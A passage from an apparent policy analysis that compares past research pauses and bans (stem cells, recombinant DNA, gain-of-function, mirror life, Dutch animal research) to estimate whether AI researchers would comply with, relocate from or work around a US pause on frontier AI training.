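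Collaboration patterns are more informative. Of the 37 derivation papers with American authors, 26 (70%) also had authors in other countries, compared with 37% of American papers on cell development and 23% of those on RNA interference. Many American scientists apparently continued the restricted work by working with foreign colleagues, and AI researchers might similarly help a team abroad without emigrating.

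Some countries went further than the United States. Vakili and colleagues classed ten, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as "constrained", typically because they had made human embryonic stem cell research illegal. These countries produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers and 25% of papers on RNA interference. Their share of human embryonic stem cell papers was thus roughly 55% to 60% lower than their share of the other two fields.

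This is the closest the stem cell studies come to showing the effect of a ban, and it moderately supports the view that researchers would comply. The ten countries kept their share of other stem cell research, so their stem cell scientists probably did not leave in large numbers. Most of those who might have done the forbidden work probably chose another topic, though local attitudes may have put some of them off anyway. However, this research grew quickly in countries that allowed it, which produced 54% of the world's papers. These bans seem to have reduced the work at home without stopping it worldwide.

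### The survey of animal researchers

The Dutch government had set a goal of leading the world in animal-free research methods by 2025. *Policy driven changes in animal research practices* (Bressers, van den Elzen and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2017 survey on how researchers would react to tighter rules. The survey asked 271 academics who worked with animals whether they would consider moving if their research were no longer allowed where they were, which is very close to the missing question about an AI pause.

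| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Would consider moving themselves or their research | 46% |
| Maybe | 23% |
| Would not | 31% |

Among researchers already working outside their native country, 67% would consider moving, compared with 41% of those in their native country. The first group had only 49 people, so its true figure could plausibly be from 53% to 79%. Still, one would expect people who have already moved once to be more willing to move again. Many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries.

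Many of those who answered "maybe" or "would not" added that they would collaborate with institutes abroad instead, which would also help the forbidden work continue.

But the 46% is a poor forecast of how many would relocate. It combines people who would move abroad with people who would stay and send their experiments elsewhere. The question also allowed for a move to another institution in the same country. Three-quarters of the full sample worked in the Netherlands, which is close to Belgium and Germany, and European Union citizens need no visa to move to either. An American AI researcher would face a much bigger move. The invitation asked people to pass the survey on, so those most upset by the government's goal may have been more likely to answer.

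Bressers and colleagues conclude that, without international coordination, research will move to less regulated countries. This conclusion goes further than their data, because nobody banned the work and they didn't follow up to see who left. Still, their respondents were considering the loss of their own daily work, which makes their answers better evidence than most surveys of AI researchers' opinions.

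### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have sometimes stopped before a government told them to. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to combine DNA from a tumor virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium, but put off the next step when a colleague warned that the result might infect laboratory workers. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the request covered work with animal tumor viruses and experiments that might make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs.

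Some scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). The people who asked for it were among the most respected in the field and were giving up experiments of their own. It also covered only some experiments and lasted only about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended in February 1975 that work resume under safety rules.

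The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, adopted rules based on those recommendations in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but researchers without NIH money mostly followed the rules voluntarily.

Reports that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments cover only researchers whose work other scientists could see. That year the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organization that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Scientists who worked openly could enforce a moratorium on one another, but they had no way to check what a hostile government was doing.

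Compliance also became more complicated as the rules lasted longer and the work's commercial value became clear. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, because it had no access to a suitable one at home. Its competitors at Genentech stayed in California, used synthetic DNA, which the rules didn't cover, and succeeded first. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an experimental treatment on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The NIH cut his funding, and he lost a senior post.

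Gilbert's team went abroad to comply with the rules, Genentech used a method the rules didn't cover, and Cline evaded them. None of the three needed to emigrate. AI researchers might also find it easier to make a short trip or redesign an experiment than to move to another country.

### Pauses on dangerous viruses and mirror life

Virologists have been through both voluntary and government pauses. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, leading flu researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days, but stopped for a year. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

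The NIH halted 21 projects but later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new system for reviewing such research. Scientists who depended on federal grants had little choice but to comply. Nobody seems to have counted how many changed topic, found other funding or moved, and so few projects were involved that even a complete count would be weak evidence about a workforce of thousands.

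The main dispute was over what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH questioned whether the pause applied to bat coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. The NIH decided that it didn't, but required EcoHealth to report any unexpectedly strong growth in the altered viruses. In 2021 the NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report one result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. An AI pause that defined forbidden work by its purpose could lead to similar arguments, especially if American money or advice supported experiments abroad.

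The mirror-life moratorium is newer and has no legal force. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Scientists might eventually be able to build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms, and human immune systems might fail to recognize it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

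No one is known to have defied the call, but there has been little opportunity, since experts thought in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Researchers disagree more about work they could do sooner, such as building a mirror-image ribosome, the structure that makes proteins. A mirror-image ribosome could help them produce long-lasting drugs but would also be a step toward a mirror cell. Frontier AI researchers would give up much more under the proposed pledge inspired by this moratorium, because they would have to stop work that already succeeds and pays very well.

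### How closely these cases resemble an AI pause

| | Stem cells | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Mirror life | AI pause in the US alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Limit on federal funding, plus some state bans | Voluntary at first, then a condition of grants | Pause in federal funding | Voluntary | Binding law |
| Alternative funding at home | Donors, companies and some states | The request covered all funders | Private money remained legal | Private money remains legal | None for frontier training |
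| Equipment | Ordinary laboratory | Ordinary laboratory for most work | High-security laboratory | Specialized laboratory | Very large data center |
| Pay | Mostly academic | Mostly academic | Mostly academic | Mostly academic | Very high |
| Rivalry between states | Moderate | Little in open research | Limited | Limited so far | Intense |
| Length | Seven and a half years | Seven months | Three years | Open-ended | Undecided |

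The stem cell data probably understate how many AI researchers would want to leave during a pause. US stem cell scientists who lost federal money could look for a donor or move to California, and the fall in moves abroad after 2004 suggests that these options kept some of them in the country. AI researchers would have no legal way to continue the paused work at home, but evidence from the ten countries with tighter stem cell laws suggests that most scientists switch to permitted work rather than leave.

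The need for chips, by contrast, should make relocation rarer in AI than it was in biology, where a stem cell scientist could start again in Singapore with a laboratory and a few colleagues.

Pay could encourage AI researchers to leave or to stay, since they could earn far more than biologists both abroad and in permitted work at home. Biologists had another reason to comply, because they needed to publish, and anyone who broke the recombinant DNA moratorium would have had to hide the results or reveal the violation by publishing them. Frontier AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who joined one abroad could build a career without publishing anything.

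Governments competed for stem cell scientists mainly for prestige and future medical business. Many officials in Washington and Beijing see AI as a matter of national security, which gives countries outside the pause more reason to recruit researchers and the paused country more reason to stop them from leaving. Biopreparat suggests that voluntary restraint can fail when governments think national security is at stake.

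The length of a pause could matter as much as its strictness. American stem cell research output was lowest in roughly the first two years of restrictions, before universities had found donors and organized separate laboratories. If the restrictions had ended in 2003, they would have looked very effective. AI researchers might find a way around a pause sooner, because a foreign company with spare chips wouldn't have to wait for a ballot measure or a new building.
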